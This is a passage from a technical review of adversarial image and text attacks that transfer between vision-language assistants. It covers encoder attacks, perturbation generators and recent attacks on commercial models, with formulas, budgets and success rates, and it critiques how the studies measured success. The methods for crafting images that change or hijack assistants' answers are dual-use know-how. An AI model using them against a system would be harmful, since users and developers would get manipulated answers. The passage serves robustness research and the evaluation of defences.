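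Text attacks matter more when one person supplies both inputs, such as someone who wants to get a picture past an automated check and can also edit the question. Developers can also use them to test whether a harmless rewording changes their system's answers. For a planted image, the relevant results are those with the original question. When the VQAttack paper tested transfer between different models, images altered by SSP changed between 7.94% and 38.26% of the correct answers on VQAv2, at a pixel budget of 16/255.

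## Can an attack on the vision encoder alone change the answers?

A multimodal assistant computes an answer in stages. If $f$ is its vision encoder, $M$ the adapter and $L$ the language model, its answer to question $q$ about image $x$ is

$$y = L\big(M(f(x)),\, q\big)$$

The photograph reaches the language model only through $f(x)$. If an attacker could alter the pizza photograph so that the encoder returned exactly the vectors it returns for a photograph of a dog, the assistant would answer every question as though the picture showed the dog, whichever language model it used. Real attacks move the vectors only part of the way, so experiments are needed to find out how often the answer changes and how well the attacker needs to know $f$.

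### Why attackers choose the encoder

Developers often take a public vision encoder and keep it frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while they train the rest of the assistant. Wu and colleagues give InstructBLIP as an example in the CoGA paper. An attacker who works out which encoder a company used can download its exact weights, even if the language model is secret.

The encoder is also a small part of the system. In four open assistants examined in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), it held 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. An attack on the encoder doesn't have to run the rest of the model, so it can be faster. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the fastest encoder attack took 5.6 seconds per image, while an attack through a whole model took 28.4 seconds.

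Zini and colleagues tested how much such an attack achieves when the attacker has the target's own encoder. Their untargeted attack maximises the mean squared difference between $f(x')$ and $f(x)$. Their targeted attack minimises the difference between $f(x')$ and the embedding of another, randomly chosen image. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and asked each assistant for a one-sentence description, and a separate language model judged whether the content had changed or matched the target. These are the success rates at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255:

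| Assistant | Encoder's share of parameters (%) | Untargeted (%) | Targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 14 | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM 7B | 1.6 | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 18 | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10 | 93.0 | 2.0 |

Ruining the description was easy on all four models, but making it match another picture was much harder. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the targeted rate stayed below 2% even with a budget four times as large. *VEAttack* (2025) also attacks only the vision encoder, to disrupt many tasks at once.

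These rates are for descriptions, and an attack can make a description wrong without changing the answer to a question about the same image. For example, the assistant may now describe the pizza as a pie but still count eight slices.

### CoGA: both encoders and nothing else

CoGA assumes the attacker knows the target's image encoder $E$ and text encoder $T$ but none of the layers after them. Wu and colleagues list three ways to get this knowledge: public weights, commercial services that return embeddings, and documentation detailed enough to rebuild the encoder. Embeddings alone would not be enough for their attack, because PGD also needs gradients.

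The attack alters the image first, by maximising

$$D\big(E(x'),\, E(x)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E(x'),\, T(t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the original question, $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha = 5$. This is Co-Attack's loss for CLIP with one change: it uses the original text where Co-Attack uses the altered text. CoGA can therefore finish the image before it touches the question. It takes ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255.

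CoGA then hides each word $w$ of the question in turn and gives it the score

$$I(w) = D\big(T(t_{\setminus w}),\, T(t)\big) + D\big(T(t_{\setminus w}),\, E(x')\big)$$

The score is high if hiding the word changes the question a lot and leaves it far from the altered image. BERT proposes substitutes for the top-ranked words. Once the attack has at least ten altered questions $t'$, it keeps the one with the highest value of

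$$0.7\, D\big(T(t'),\, E(x')\big) - 0.3\, D\big(T(t'),\, T(t)\big)$$

Suppose "How many boxes of pizza are there?" has a distance of 0.90 from the altered image and 0.50 from the original question, while the version with "pieces" has distances of 0.80 and 0.10. Their scores are 0.48 and 0.53, so CoGA chooses "pieces". Without the penalty for distance from the original question, it would have chosen "boxes", which would change the question's correct answer.

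Wu and colleagues report success rates on VQAv2 of 66.86% for ALBEF and 44.10% for BLIP, but they altered both the image and the question, so these rates don't show the effect of the image alone. A plain PGD attack on the image reached 41.30% for ALBEF and 15.89% for BLIP. In an ablation on visual entailment with ALBEF, the image loss contributed less than the choice of text. Setting $\alpha$ to zero lowered success from 36.51% to 34.41%, while choosing the final text without regard to the altered image lowered it to 31.51%.

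For BLIP on VQA, the paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.9993 between the embeddings of the clean and altered images, but this figure probably compares their pixels. If it did compare embeddings, the angle between them would be only about two degrees, which would suggest that the image attack hardly does anything. The paper also reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 5/255 per pixel value, and a change of that size gives a pixel similarity of about 0.999. The paper's plot of the embeddings shows the altered images far from the clean ones.

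CoGA depends heavily on having the right encoder. Wu and colleagues made image-caption pairs on CLIP with the encoder ViT-B/16 and tested them on other versions of CLIP. The task was retrieval on Flickr30K, not VQA:

| Target's image encoder | Success at finding a caption (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (the one attacked) | 81.1 |
| ViT-B/32 (larger patches) | 12.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger network) | 11.0 |
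| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 15.8 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 16.0 |

On ViT-B/16, BERT-Attack reached 12.9% by changing only the caption. CoGA's remaining success on the other encoders is about what a text attack would achieve, so its image perturbation seems to have lost nearly all its effect. Knowing that a company uses CLIP is therefore of little use to an attacker using CoGA who doesn't know which version. CoGA takes only ten steps and uses neither momentum nor augmentation, which might have preserved more of the effect.

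On VQA, inputs made with ALBEF fooled BLIP almost as often as inputs made with BLIP's own encoders, but changes to the questions could explain that. Wu and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that CoGA's performance drops on the assistants MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA.

### QAVA: one image for questions the attacker hasn't seen

An adversarial image planted on a web page has to work for whatever people ask about it, and an image attacked using only one question works poorly for others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks through the whole InstructBLIP model and measured its score over fifty questions. The score fell from 78.00 to 57.07 when the attack used one question, and to 42.41 when it used all fifty.

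QAVA instead attacks InstructBLIP's Q-former with random questions $q_1, \dots, q_K$, usually ten. For each question, the Q-former $Q$ passes on 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, and the attack maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{32 \cdot 768}\, \big\lVert Q(f(x'), q_k) - Q(f(x), q_k) \big\rVert^2$$

For the pizza photograph, one of the sampled questions might be "What color is the bus?" There is no bus, but the Q-former still returns features, and the attack pushes them away from their original values. QAVA requires a little more knowledge than an attack on the encoder alone, because the attacker also needs the Q-former.

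With ten random questions and a budget of 8/255, InstructBLIP's scores changed as follows:

| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 94.29 | 73.83 |
| Number | 69.68 | 43.25 |
| Other | 66.98 | 22.11 |
| All | 78.00 | 44.85 |

Accuracy fell least on yes-or-no questions, partly because a model that could not use the image at all would still get about half of them right by guessing.

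The number of sampled questions hardly matters, since the score was 45.70 with one random question and 44.07 with twenty-five. The choice of what to attack matters far more. With one random question, attacking the assistant's final output left the score at 62.81, 17 points higher than attacking the Q-former. Drawing fresh questions at every step helped somewhat, lowering the score from 44.85 to 41.14.

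QAVA took 5% of the time and a fifth of the memory of the attack that used all fifty questions. It also lowered InstructBLIP's score on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people, from 33.08 to 10.69. An attack with access to each question lowered it to 10.48.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tested the images on other assistants, all from 2023. BLIP-2 is the predecessor of InstructBLIP, and both use the vision encoder EVA-CLIP and a Q-former. FlanT5 and Vicuna are language models. These are VQAv2 scores:

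| Images made on | BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XL) | InstructBLIP (FlanT5-XL) | InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.05 | 74.54 | 78.00 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XL) | 32.28 | 45.64 | 48.10 |
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5-XL) | 28.18 | 34.31 | 45.34 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 22.85 | 38.53 | 44.85 |

Images made on InstructBLIP with FlanT5 lowered the Vicuna version's score to 45.34, almost as far as images made on the Vicuna version itself. The two versions share a vision encoder but use different language models, a combination that Malik and colleagues' experiment did not include. Both versions also have Q-formers, so the vision encoder may not be the only reason the attack transferred.

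The attack transferred much less well to LLaVA, which has a different CLIP encoder and no Q-former. LLaVA's score stayed around 65 even when the attack used momentum and augmentation. The contrast is greater in captioning. Images made on InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B lowered the CIDEr score of MiniGPT-4, which also uses EVA-CLIP and a Q-former, from 89.7 to 12.9, and LLaVA's from 116.9 to 82.3.

### Grounding-Driven Attack: where to put the perturbation

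Zhang, Bai and colleagues wanted an attack that works when the target's encoder is unknown. They define encoder-based transferability for a single case. Let $\delta$ be a perturbation made on a surrogate encoder $S$, and let the target $V$ consist of an encoder $f_V$, an adapter $M_V$ and a language model $L_V$. Then

$$\mathcal{T}(S \to V;\, x, q, y) = \mathbf{1}\Big[L_V\big(M_V(f_V(x + \delta)),\, q\big) \neq y\Big]$$

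which is 1 if the answer differs from the label $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. For this to happen, the perturbation must change the features of an encoder it was not made on, and the change must survive the adapter and the language model. The definition also gives a 1 for any question that the target would have got wrong anyway.

They then measured whether models give weight to the same parts of an image. They took each model's top 20% of image patches and, for each pair of models, divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%.

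| Comparison | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and its own type of encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.03 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.02 |
| SigLIP (another encoder) and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA and Grad-ECLIP | 0.223 | 0.33 |

The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 is no better than chance, so even an attacker who has the right type of encoder can't tell from its attention which parts of the picture the assistant will use. Grad-ECLIP does better. It marks the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between an image and a given text, here a caption. Masking those patches removed more keywords from an assistant's caption than masking the same number at random.

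The Grounding-Driven Attack uses these patches as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a short caption of the image.
2. Grad-ECLIP turns the caption into a map $m$ of relevant pixels.
3. The attack allows larger changes where $m$ is larger.
4. PGD pushes the altered image away from the caption and from the clean image. It also takes each noun phrase in the caption, such as "a pizza", and pushes the features of the matching patches away from their clean average.

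For an image with $R^2$ pixels and an average budget of $\epsilon$, the limit at pixel $i$ is

$$\epsilon_i = r\epsilon + \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,(1 - r)\,\epsilon R^2$$

where $r$ is the share of the budget that the attack spreads evenly. Suppose a tiny image has four pixels, with $\epsilon = 8/255$, $r = 0.2$ and relevances of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The limits are then about 17/255, 7/255, 4/255 and 4/255. The average is still 8/255, but the most relevant pixel may change by twice that.

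This makes the comparison with older attacks somewhat uneven, because they can change each pixel by at most 8/255. In captioning, the full attack fooled Qwen2.5-VL 39.0% of the time, compared with 31.4% for VT-Attack, the strongest older method. With the budget spread evenly, the rate fell to 31.2%, so the attack's entire lead on that model came from concentrating the budget. On LLaVA and InternVL3, the evenly spread version still led by three or four points. The concentrated changes don't appear to be more visible overall. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, this attack's images scored 0.916 and VT-Attack's scored 0.898.

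The VQA test used 1,000 questions from TextVQA, with perturbations made on CLIP ViT-L/14. Zhang, Bai and colleagues call the results success rates, but they report high rates for clean images too, so the figures must be error rates. The last column converts them into the smallest share of correct answers that the attack can have destroyed:

| Target | Clean images (%) | Seven older attacks (%) | Grounding-Driven Attack (%) | Correct answers lost, at least (%) |
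|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 51.2 | 58.8–63.2 | 64.2 | 27 |
| InternVL3 | 41.6 | 52.4–56.6 | 60.2 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.4 | 52.8–56.4 | 58.4 | 48 |
| Kimi-VL | 8.0 | 51.0–55.8 | 56.2 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 37.6–41.4 | 43.0 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.2 | 34.6–38.0 | 38.0 | 25 |

An attack on one public encoder can evidently change many answers from assistants that use other encoders, but I hesitate to attribute these changes to the direction of the perturbation.

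The older attacks differ greatly in captioning, where one of the weakest fooled Qwen2.5-VL 19.0% of the time, but their results on TextVQA are all within a few points of each other. Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL also lost more correct answers than LLaVA, although LLaVA's encoder is most like the surrogate. Any noise of this size may make small letters harder to read. The comparison doesn't include a test with random noise, which would show how much of the damage comes from this.

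### Training a network to produce the perturbations

All these attacks start from scratch for each new image. A perturbation generator is a network trained on many images to produce perturbations, so it needs only a quick forward pass for each new image.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained such a generator on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web, without using any labels. Their attack is targeted. To make a pizza photograph pass for a dog:

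1. A frozen CLIP encoder turns a photograph of a dog into an embedding $z$.
2. The generator turns $z$ into noise within a budget of 16/255.
3. The attacker adds the noise to the pizza photograph.

In training, the photograph that receives the noise is a random one. If $z'_i$ is the embedding of the photograph carrying the noise for image $i$, the generator minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z'_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(z_i \cdot z'_j / \tau)}$$

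This is CLIP's training objective with an altered image in place of the caption. The noise depends only on the dog, so the attacker can add the same noise to any photograph.

The training took 520,000 steps on three A100 processors, but the weights are public. *VisInject* (2026) describes reusing them without retraining, which takes very little computation for each new photograph.

In retrieval, a generator that was pre-trained and then fine-tuned transferred much better than one trained from scratch. But the attack's lead over older ones depended on two more encoders, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues added as surrogates during fine-tuning. On visual entailment, the attack succeeded 44.8% of the time with these encoders and 17.5% without them, while the best older attack reached 24.8%. Captioning showed the same pattern on all four models tested. The researchers did not test VQA.

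AnyAttack succeeded only 0.4% of the time in a November 2026 test by Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, reported in *Beyond Random Starts*. They had six open assistants caption each altered image and its target image, and counted a success if a language model rated the captions as similar enough. Zhang, Ye and colleagues had used a less strict test on commercial assistants, which showed the assistant the target's caption and accepted "partially relevant" as a success. By that measure, AnyAttack had fooled GPT-4o mini with 38 of 100 images.

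Shahgir and colleagues' own generator, SPARK, also takes the photograph to be altered as an input, and it improves its perturbation over several passes:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + G\big(x,\, z,\, \tanh(h_k),\, k\big), \qquad \delta_k = \epsilon \tanh(h_k)$$

Here $G$ is the network, $x$ the photograph, $z$ the target's embeddings from three encoders, and $h_k$ a running state. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation $\delta_k$ can't exceed the budget. An attacker can use the result directly or as the starting point for an ordinary gradient attack, such as PRAFAttack, which matches the features of several surrogate encoders. These are average success rates at 16/255:

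| Attack | Compute per image (trillion operations) | Familiar classes (%) | New classes (%) | Another dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.013 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| SPARK, four passes | 0.37 | 53.4 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 57.0 | 61.6 | 58.8 | 43.0 |
| SPARK, then PRAFAttack | 57.4 | 69.0 | 66.6 | 52.0 |

SPARK alone came within about eight points of PRAFAttack with less than 1% of the computation, but only on the kinds of objects it had seen in training. Using it as a starting point for PRAFAttack helped on all three sets of images. With this start, 50 steps of PRAFAttack achieved more (63.4%) than 300 steps without it. These comparisons exclude the computation used for training, so a generator saves computation overall only for someone who wants to alter many images.

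Generators can overfit to their surrogates, just as single perturbations do. When Shahgir and colleagues gave each of the four passes its own network, the training loss improved but success on the targets fell from 53.4% to 50.8%. A generator also seems to work best at the perturbation budget it was trained for. Scaling or clipping SPARK's perturbations to 8/255 gave a success rate of at most 5.3%, while retraining the generator for that budget gave 22.1%.

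### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker who has the target's exact encoder can do serious damage without the language model or the question. The QAVA results are the best evidence for this in VQA, although the attacker there also had a Q-former.

An attack that uses a single surrogate works much better when the surrogate matches the target's encoder exactly than when it is only similar. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attacked LLaVA's captions using four surrogates. The Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded 55.4% of the time with CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses, and 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. It succeeded 34.2% of the time with SigLIP, which also learned from image-text pairs, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The success rate fell less sharply than CoGA's, though the two attacks differ in task and method.

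An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can make up for much of this by using several surrogate encoders at once. When PRAFAttack used five encoders instead of three, its average success rate on the six open assistants rose from 61.6% to 72.6%. Although one of the five came from InternVL3, the attack succeeded about as often on the related InternVL3.5 (79.2%) as on Qwen3-VL (79.4%) and Gemma 4 (77.9%). On three commercial assistants from 2026, the same attack averaged 48.8%, or 53.2% when it started from SPARK's perturbation.

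That success required a perturbation budget of 16/255 and hundreds of optimization steps through several encoders, and it was measured by whether captions named the wrong object. An assistant that mistakes a pizza for a dog will presumably also fail when asked how many slices there are, but nobody has measured how often these attacks change the answers to specific questions.

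## How well do these attacks transfer to current multimodal assistants?

Researchers have tested transferred attacks on assistants as recent as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with success rates from under 20% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in the task. Some researchers asked the assistants whether an image and a caption match, and many asked for a description of the image. Fewer asked questions that have a correct answer, as VQA does.

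### Does the caption match the image?

Ren and colleagues altered images and captions from Flickr30K with SimVLA and three older attacks. They used ALBEF as the surrogate, a pixel budget of 2/255 and one replaced word. They then asked each assistant whether the altered caption matched the altered image. Their prompt told the assistant to overlook small differences and to answer "mismatch" only if a main object or key attribute was clearly missing or contradicted. Every "mismatch" counted as a successful attack:

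| Assistant | SGA (%) | DRA (%) | SA-AET (%) | SimVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08 | 90.14 | 90.20 | 94.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60 | 51.12 | 51.38 | 70.58 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.57 | 61.58 | 61.44 | 72.43 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.92 | 18.06 | 17.96 | 34.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.44 | 22.86 | 22.66 | 49.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.70 | 32.20 | 31.50 | 56.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03 | 19.57 | 19.24 | 45.16 |

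As in SADCA's yes-or-no test, the question contains the altered caption, so "mismatch" can be the correct reply. For example, it is correct under the prompt's rules if the attack changes "A man slices a pizza" to "A man slices a cake".

Ren and colleagues also give no results for unaltered pairs. LLaVA's rates exceed 90% for every attack, so it may reject most captions even without an attack. GPT-5.5 rejected about 19% of the pairs altered by SA-AET. Altered pairs are unlikely to match better than unaltered ones, so it probably rejected no more than about 19% of the unaltered pairs. Even at 19%, SimVLA would have changed at least (45.16 − 19)/(100 − 19), or 32%, of the verdicts that were "match" before the attack.

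Most of those changes probably came from the replaced words. In Ren and colleagues' retrieval tests on Flickr30K, images altered with plain PGD on ALBEF at the same budget fooled other models only 4% to 10% of the time when retrieving captions and 8% to 15% of the time when retrieving images. SGA also did slightly worse than DRA and SA-AET in retrieval, but it drew twice as many "mismatch" replies from GPT-5.5. It may have chosen words that were more plainly wrong. The automatic measure of word similarity doesn't show whether it did, because all four attacks scored about the same.

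GPT-5 Nano replied "mismatch" less often than the larger GPT-5 Mini under every attack. The larger model may be better at noticing a wrong word, in which case "mismatch" is not always an error.

Ren and colleagues don't report results for the altered caption alone or the altered photograph alone, so their effects can't be separated. They also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on only 1,000 pairs, probably from about 200 photographs, so SimVLA's four-point lead over SGA on GPT-5.5 could be partly due to chance.

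### Chain of Attack: a new caption at every step

Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, altered only the image, which avoids the problem of changed words. Their attack, presented at CVPR 2025, is targeted. To make a pizza photograph pass for a dog on a beach, it would work like this:

1. Take the target caption, "A dog on a beach", and have an image generator draw it.
2. Caption the original photograph.
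3. Combine each image $I$ with its caption $T$ into one vector, $F = \alpha E(I) + (1-\alpha)\,T_e(T)$, where $E$ and $T_e$ are the surrogate's image and text encoders. Call the results $F_{\text{clean}}$ and $F_{\text{target}}$.
4. Have a small captioning model describe the current altered image, and combine the two into $F_{\text{adv}}$.
5. Take a PGD step on the image that raises $\operatorname{sim}(F_{\text{target}}, F_{\text{adv}}) - \beta \operatorname{sim}(F_{\text{clean}}, F_{\text{adv}})$.
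6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the attack has taken 100 steps.

In one example, the captions went from a rooster in a garden to a girl with flowers, then to a bouquet in a shop window, and finally to flowers in a vase.

The new captions seem to add little to the attack. A generated caption passes no gradient back to the pixels. If the similarity is a plain dot product, as in the published algorithm, the caption only adds a constant to each similarity and can hardly affect the next step. With cosine similarity, the caption has some influence because it changes the length and direction of $F_{\text{adv}}$. In an ablation on Unidiffuser, captioning at every step raised the targeted score from 90.6% to 91.7%.

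Xie and colleagues used one surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/16, and a budget of 8/255. They asked assistants "What is the content of this image?" and had a language model score each reply 1 if it fitted the target, 0.5 if it was unrelated to both the original and the target, and 0 if it still fitted the original. They report a targeted success rate of 14.5% on LLaVA-7B and 12.3% on LLaVA-13B, and say the attack fooled these models 28.4% and 24.3% of the time.

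The targeted rates are much less impressive than they look, because the paper defines them as the average score. If a share $c$ of the replies fitted the target and a share $w$ were merely wrong, then

$$\text{targeted rate} = c + \frac{w}{2}, \qquad \text{fooled rate} = c + w, \qquad c = 2 \times \text{targeted rate} - \text{fooled rate}$$

For LLaVA-7B, $c$ is 0.6% (29.0 − 28.4), and for LLaVA-13B it is 0.3%, compared with 89.5% for Unidiffuser. By this definition, the attack often made the LLaVA models produce a wrong description, but almost never the one the attacker wanted.

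The supplement to *Chain of Attack* also reports a targeted rate of 11.4% and a fooled rate of 22.5% for GPT-4o, which again imply that only 0.3% of replies fitted the target. These results need some caution because all six similarity scores listed for the attack on GPT-4o are identical to those for LLaVA-7B in the main paper, so at least part of that row is probably a copying error.

### What Chain of Attack did to answers

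The supplement includes a VQA test on TextVQA, with LLaVA-13B as the target:

| Images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 67 |
| AttackBard | 66 |
| Mix.Attack | 63 |
| MF-it (matches the target text) | 55 |
| MF-ii (matches a generated target image) | 42 |
| Chain of Attack | 33 |

Xie and colleagues describe the last result as a 50.7% fall in accuracy. This is relative to the clean score, and the absolute fall is 34 percentage points. Any wrong answer lowered the accuracy, so the result is compatible with the attack's near-total failure to make LLaVA-13B describe the target.

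Noise easily obscures small letters, and the test has no comparison with random noise. But AttackBard barely lowered the accuracy, apparently with the same pixel budget, so the amount of noise can't be the whole explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain. Every accuracy is a whole percentage, which may mean Xie and colleagues used only 100 questions. If so, chance alone could shift each result by about five points.

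They also show two conversations with LLaVA. In one, the original photograph showed an ostrich, and the user asked where the dog was. LLaVA correctly replied that there was no dog. Given the altered image, it said the dog was running through the grass in a field.

A visible change can also insert an object into an answer. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that uses a logo. The paper reused images optimised for classification to attack VQA on older assistants, including LLaVA, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The target object appeared in 23.36% of answers to object-recognition questions about ordinary photographs and 47.26% of answers about infrared images. The scoring distinguished between an object in the scene and a picture printed on the logo.

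### Why a generated target image can mislead the attack

Matching a generated image worked better than matching the target text in the TextVQA test. But a generated image contains details that the text doesn't specify. An image generated from "a dog on a beach" will show a particular breed and sky, and perhaps a boat. Matching that image would then include matching the boat, which the attacker doesn't need.

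*Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combined a gradient towards the generated image with one towards the target text, using weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The two gradients conflicted, meaning the angle between them exceeded 90 degrees, in 15.5% of 200 samples at the first step, 76.5% at step 150 and 83.5% at step 299.

Their method, TGGR, removes the part of the image gradient $g_I$ that works against the text gradient $g_T$:

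$$g_I' = g_I - \frac{\langle g_I, g_T\rangle}{\lVert g_T\rVert^2}\, g_T \qquad \text{if } \langle g_I, g_T\rangle < 0$$

Suppose the generated image gives the direction (3, −1) and the text gives (0, 1). The ordinary mixture is (2.1, −0.4), which moves away from the text's meaning. TGGR first changes (3, −1) to (3, 0), so the mixture becomes (2.1, 0.3). The attack then uses only the sign of each entry, so with many pixel values, a step can still move away from the text's meaning.

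Huang and colleagues take the growing conflict as direct evidence that invented details harm the attack, but some conflict would appear with any two targets that differ. Near the best compromise between them, the weighted gradients almost cancel, so they must point in nearly opposite directions. The success rates are better evidence that the text helps. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the image target alone, 74% with the text alone, 92% with the ordinary mixture and 96% with TGGR.

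Most of the gain came from adding the text, and only the last four points came from removing conflicts. All the success rates in the paper are even percentages, which would be unlikely with 200 test images but expected with 50. If the paper tested only 50, the last four points amount to two images.

Huang and colleagues asked each assistant for a one-sentence description of the image, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o scored the description's similarity to the target text above 0.3. This criterion seems lenient. AnyAttack had a success rate between 42% and 48% on all four assistants they tested, whereas Shahgir and colleagues measured 0.4% using a stricter comparison on other assistants.

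### Attention Hijacking: one reply for every question

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered images to make an assistant give one fixed reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", to any question about them. They had full access to the assistant and ran the attack through its language model. Their loss makes the fixed reply more likely. It also makes the language model give image tokens, on average, at least 1.5 times as much attention as words from the question, so the question's wording has less influence on the reply.

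The attack worked well on InternVL-2.5, the assistant used to make the images. When asked VQAv2 questions unrelated to the image, InternVL-2.5 gave exactly the chosen reply 87.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% for PGD. But Wang and colleagues found only weak transfer when they showed images made on InternVL-2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. They give no figures, but say that PGD, the momentum attack MIM and a recent attack called VMA also transferred weakly.

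They suggest that the attention pattern may not survive in a model with a different structure. This can't be the main reason, because the other three attacks don't try to control attention and also transferred poorly. The goal, the budget and the surrogate explain more of the contrast with the other attacks:

| Attack | Surrogate | Pixel budget | What counted as success | Result on another model |
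|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimVLA | ALBEF | 2/255, plus one word | A "mismatch" reply | 45.16% on GPT-5.5 |
| Chain of Attack | One CLIP model | 8/255 | A wrong description | 24.3% on LLaVA-13B |
| Chain of Attack | One CLIP model | 8/255 | A description of the target | About 0.3% on LLaVA-13B |
| TGGR | Three CLIP models | 16/255 | A description similar to the target | 96% on GPT-4o |
| Attention Hijacking | InternVL-2.5 | 16/255 | The exact reply, character for character | Weak, no figures |

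TGGR and Attention Hijacking both used a pixel budget of 16/255, so the budget doesn't explain the difference between them. A larger budget also did little for Chain of Attack. When Xie and colleagues increased it from 8/255 to 32/255, the similarity between LLaVA-7B's replies and the target text rose only from 48.7 to 49.3, compared with 44.6 for clean images.

The choice of surrogate seems to matter much more. Huang and colleagues also tested AttackVLM, an older attack, with each of their three CLIP models separately. It succeeded at most 6% of the time on GPT-4o, while M-Attack, which used all three models together and matched random crops of the image, reached 82%. The crops may account for part of this gain. Wang and colleagues used a single assistant as the surrogate, and Malik and colleagues had found that attacks made through a whole assistant transferred poorly between unrelated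 vision encoders.

Transfer also depends on what the attack tries to make the model say. An attack that targets the answer "dog" can draw on features that are partly similar across many encoders, because they all learned from pictures of dogs. A target such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" doesn't describe anything in a picture, so the attack has to find image features that trigger that sentence in one particular language model. Those features are unlikely to have the same effect on another model.

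Weak transfer of an exact reply also doesn't mean that the other assistants answered correctly. If Qwen2.5-VL had wrongly counted four slices in an altered pizza photograph, Wang and colleagues' measure would still have recorded a failed attack.

### The newest assistants

In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten leading commercial assistants. Their attack, O-Attack, makes an image resemble a target scene to other models, using the same kind of CLIP surrogates as M-Attack. These are the success rates they highlight:

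| Assistant | M-Attack (%) | O-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 80.9 |

Most older attacks match only the final output of the surrogate's encoders. Nie and colleagues compared the last five layers of several models, measuring whether two layers represented the same inputs as similar. They found that some earlier layers of a CLIP surrogate resembled layers of InternVL-3.5 more closely than the final layers resembled each other. O-Attack therefore matches the target at several late layers of both the image and text encoders. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates so that the perturbation can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

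O-Attack's loss rewards a high average match with the target and penalises differences between surrogates. For example, the loss would favour a perturbation that scored 0.6 on two surrogates over one that scored 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other, even though their averages are equal. The strongest older attack in the comparison was 11.6 points behind O-Attack on average, a much smaller gap than the one with M-Attack.

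Nie and colleagues show one image that led six commercial assistants to describe the target, a market scene, both when asked to describe the image and when asked questions about it. This example shows transfer to VQA, but the 77.1% does not measure how often assistants answer visual questions incorrectly.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) looks for better places to put the perturbation. Its attack, VISTA, hides parts of the image and has an assistant describe what remains. For example, if hiding a pizza changes the description a lot but hiding the tablecloth doesn't, the attack perturbs the pizza more. VISTA takes its gradients from a varied set of surrogates, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the encoders of open assistants.

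In tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA's highest success rate was 93% when it queried only an open assistant while making the image, and 97% when it could query the target. An attack succeeded if the target's reply described the attacker's chosen content, usually after a request to describe the image. The altered images had a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of less than about 8/255 per pixel value.

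None of these studies reports results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, and older results are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on them. M-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' test but only 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' test. The two tests may have scored success differently, but newer assistants seem harder for M-Attack to fool. O-Attack, however, succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 without access to the model.

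## What protects a question-answering system against transferred attacks?

A developer can clean an image before the model processes it, check the question for altered words, or train the model so that small changes affect it less. Most of the evidence on VQA concerns training, and in most of those experiments the attacker had full access to the model. A model that resists such an attack will usually resist a transferred one too, because an attacker with only a surrogate model has less information about the target. But a defence that stops images made on another model can still fail against an attacker who knows about the defence.

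### Cleaning the image

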